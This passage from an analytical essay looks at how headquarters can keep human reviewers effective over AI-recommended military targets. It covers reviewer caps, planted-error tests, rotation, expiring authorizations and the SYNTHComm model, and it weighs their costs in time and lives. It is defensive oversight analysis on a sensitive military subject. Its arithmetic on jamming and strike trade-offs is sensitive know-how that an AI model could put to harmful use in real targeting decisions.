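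*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. If the software points to a truck's stabilizing legs in a picture, an analyst can quickly check that they are there, but checking that three weeks of the truck's movements match a launcher's takes much longer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved people's use of AI advice. The common types of explanation had no effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. But 20 of the 22 studies tested novices. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found in three studies that the best design also depends on the task, and it recommends separately measuring how people respond to right advice and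 to wrong advice.

At level 2, a second opinion could be a rival plan that assumes the truck is carrying pipe, or the best argument against the top plan. War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. But constant objections could make officers distrust the AI in general. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a second opinion that disagreed made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was right. And if the red team learned from the same data as the first system, its agreement would reassure officers without giving them new evidence.

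### Making time for the hard cases

A headquarters can cap the number of recommendations each reviewer handles. At 40 in a 12-hour shift, a reviewer has an average of 18 minutes for each, and twenty reviewers can handle 800 a day. If the software proposes 1,000 a day, the headquarters needs five more reviewers. Otherwise 200 recommendations go unreviewed each day, and whoever orders the queue decides which ones.

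The cap is useful only if a commander cannot lift it as soon as pressure rises, which is when reviewers need it. It also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the 18 minutes, and extra time helps little if they can't understand the advice. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic controller whose software recommends a landing sequence the controller can't understand. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the software or follow it blindly.

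A second reviewer for each target helps less if that person sees the first reviewer's verdict, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Two reviewers working separately offer better protection, but they take twice the staff time.

A headquarters could instead send only the hard cases to slower review. It should identify them by facts that a clerk can check, such as whether the newest picture is more than a month old or whether only one source supports the listing. The software's confidence is a poor way to identify hard cases because it can be based on an outdated entry.

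Slow review of a random sample would catch some of the mistakes that these triggers miss. Suppose 18 of a day's 900 easy cases are wrong, and the headquarters sends 45 to slow review. The sample will include at least one mistake on about 60 per cent of days, and a week of samples will almost certainly include one. At an hour per case, this takes almost four extra reviewers. The samples will miss most of the mistakes, but they can show that the "easy" cases aren't safe to review quickly.

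### How can a supervisor stay alert?

Airports use software to counter the boredom of looking for rare threats. The software projects pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners see more threats than they otherwise would and learn whether they caught them, and the airport can measure their performance.

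Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea in a simpler search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 practice screens with feedback to every 250 real ones, the students found more of the Ts on the real screens with hardly any extra false alarms, but took about 8 per cent longer to clear a screen with no T.

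In a later experiment the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Planting launchers under tarpaulins may therefore do little to help people find launchers hidden in barns.

These experiments concern things that people overlook. Reviewers of AI-proposed targets would also need planted wrong recommendations, such as a school labelled as a barracks, which Becker's experiments did not include. A headquarters would know the right answer for each planted case, which it normally does not know for recommendations made in war. Five planted cases in one shift are too few to judge a reviewer by, but twenty such shifts would provide 100. If the reviewer catches 60 of them, the true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

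A false target planted to test a reviewer could be passed to a weapon. The system has to remove it as soon as the reviewer has answered, before anyone else acts on it. Air defence crews should be tested with planted errors in a simulator between watches, because they might fire at a fake missile on a live Patriot console.

Supervisors can also rotate. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests short watches, but each new supervisor needs time to understand the situation. If each supervisor spends 15 minutes alongside the previous one before a half-hour watch, the post takes 50 per cent more staff time.

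The evidence on mandatory pauses is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which making people wait before responding did not stop them from missing rare targets. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before the advice, when people could still form their own view of the picture. A pause after the officer has made up their mind may only delay the decision without improving it.

Under adjustable autonomy, the machine takes over more of the work when the operator is overloaded and hands some back when the workload is low. An operator with six drones might steer two during a quiet period and none during an attack. This could ease both boredom and overload, but the decision to fire should not shift with workload, because humans would then lose control of it when attacks were most frequent. Operators also have to know which mode the system is in, as the second Patriot shootdown showed.

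### A name, a log and an expiry time

A named authorizer is one person who answers for a decision and whom an inquiry can find. Caspar and colleagues' experiments with electric shocks suggest why naming someone might change behaviour, since people may act worse when others can't trace a decision to them. But the small effect of cash rewards showed that having more at stake doesn't guarantee better judgment. The authorizer must also be able to see the evidence and refuse, because otherwise naming them only determines in advance who will be blamed. At level 4, it makes sense to name one person to vouch for the tests and another to vouch for the area and hours.

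A decision log can help an inquiry into a strike like the one at Minab, and it can also reveal changes in how a reviewer works. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If a reviewer who used to reject 8 per cent of recommendations now rejects 1 per cent, either the software has improved or the reviewer has stopped checking them. Writing 40 entries at two minutes each takes 80 minutes of a 12-hour shift. People can also fill in a log without thinking, as Bainbridge warned.

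Authorizations can be set to expire unless somebody looks at a fresh picture and renews them. In the valley example, the strike came twenty minutes after the news of the families, so an hourly authorization renewed just before they arrived would not have saved them. With a 15-minute limit, the operator who heard about the families on the radio could have let the authorization lapse before the strike.

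Shorter limits are more vulnerable to jamming because they require more renewals. If the enemy blocks 5 per cent of renewals, about 77 per cent of six-hour missions with hourly renewal will last the full time, but only about 31 per cent of those with renewal every 15 minutes will. The munition also needs a radio receiver and must abort automatically when its permission runs out.

### SYNTHComm

In an April 2026 essay, Annett and Giordano combine several of these measures in a model they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It includes compulsory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", transparent outputs, auditable decision logs, and levels of autonomy that commanders adjust to the mission and its risk. A threshold might be the point at which a level 5 system would first attack supply trucks as well as launchers. Annett and Giordano don't define any thresholds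 or say who would set them.

In their 2025 account of the model, Annett and Giordano wanted to give AI more freedom to sort information but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. This is hard to reconcile with their later table, because the rule would forbid levels 4 and 5 in the use of force.

*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), published a month after the checkpoint proposal, argues that stopping for human input slows the machine and leaves the person with few options. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software beforehand instead. It describes the system's behaviour as a spectrum, from slow-changing parts such as the mission's aims to quick reactions to events. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part, as an equalizer adjusts bass and treble. But the paper doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of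 a decision to attack a truck, so it is unclear how an engineer would apply the function. The approach also brings back a problem from level 2, because somebody sets the weights long before the truck appears.

Checkpoints for a few decisions could work alongside built-in limits for the rest, but the essays don't specify which decisions need checkpoints. They also report no test of the model. The university's notice of a journal article on the model, *AI Versus AI* (2026), says that Annett and Giordano "propose and define" it and mentions no trial.

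For now, SYNTHComm can be judged only by the evidence for its parts. Experiments offer little evidence that transparent outputs help unless people can check them quickly. Its checkpoints resemble the Patriot units' standby rule, which failed to prevent the second shootdown.

### What if the enemy doesn't wait?

The main objection to these measures is that they take time, and delay can get people killed. While an analyst writes down a first answer, a targeted launcher may fire or drive away, and an opponent whose machines act without approval may strike first. Annett and Giordano reply that better judgment can justify some delay, but whether it does depends on the target.

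Suppose a two-minute check on 100 suspected launchers prevents four wrong strikes that would have killed three people each, but lets five real launchers escape, each of which then kills two people. Counting lives alone, the check saves twelve people and leads to ten deaths. If ten launchers escape, it leads to twenty deaths, more than it prevents. The same check on 100 buildings lets no targets escape, because buildings don't move.

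A headquarters can therefore reserve delay for decisions that are risky and can wait. Defence against an incoming missile is risky but can't wait, which is the argument for allowing automatic fire within narrow limits. Decisions without lethal effects need less of people's time, and Scherrenburg suggests in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* that AI might validate them in a simulated environment.

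When a target is urgent but uncertain, like the truck under the tarpaulin, people can do some of the judging beforehand. Analysts can collect pictures of the local farmers' trucks before the first launcher appears, and the liaison officer can report each morning where people are laying pipe. That leaves the two minutes for comparing this truck with known ones.

Another reply is that staff can use the time saved on sorting to judge. If software cuts the time to prepare a target from three hours to ten minutes, a headquarters that adds half an hour of checking is still more than two hours faster. War on the Rocks argues that AI could also speed up the checking, for example by finding relevant precedents, but accepts that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time saved. Commanders may also use the time to strike more targets, as they did on the first day of the war with Iran. The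 reply is much stronger when a cap on targets prevents this.

### Matching the measure to the level

Before choosing among these measures, a headquarters needs to know whether its reviewers more often accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. It can test this by planting some of each. Forcing suits reviewers who accept too much. For those who reject too much, explanations they can check quickly may work better, along with feedback on the good recommendations they turned down. Caps and slower review apply wherever people approve individual targets.

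| Level | Measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Record a first answer before showing the software's; train with both missed objects and wrong labels | Moderate: controlled experiments with civilians, but some forcing designs failed |
| 2. Advisory | Show a rival plan and a checkable reason against the top one; cap recommendations | Limited for second opinions, which helped in civilian studies but can cause general distrust; arithmetic for caps |
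| 3. Supervisory | Use planted errors that resemble real ones; rotate supervisors | Moderate for planted targets in simple visual searches; mainly reasoning for rotation |
| 4. Conditional | Let authorizations expire; name an authorizer and log the reasons | Arithmetic and argument |
| 5. High | Require human approval before the system adopts a new category of target | Argument only |
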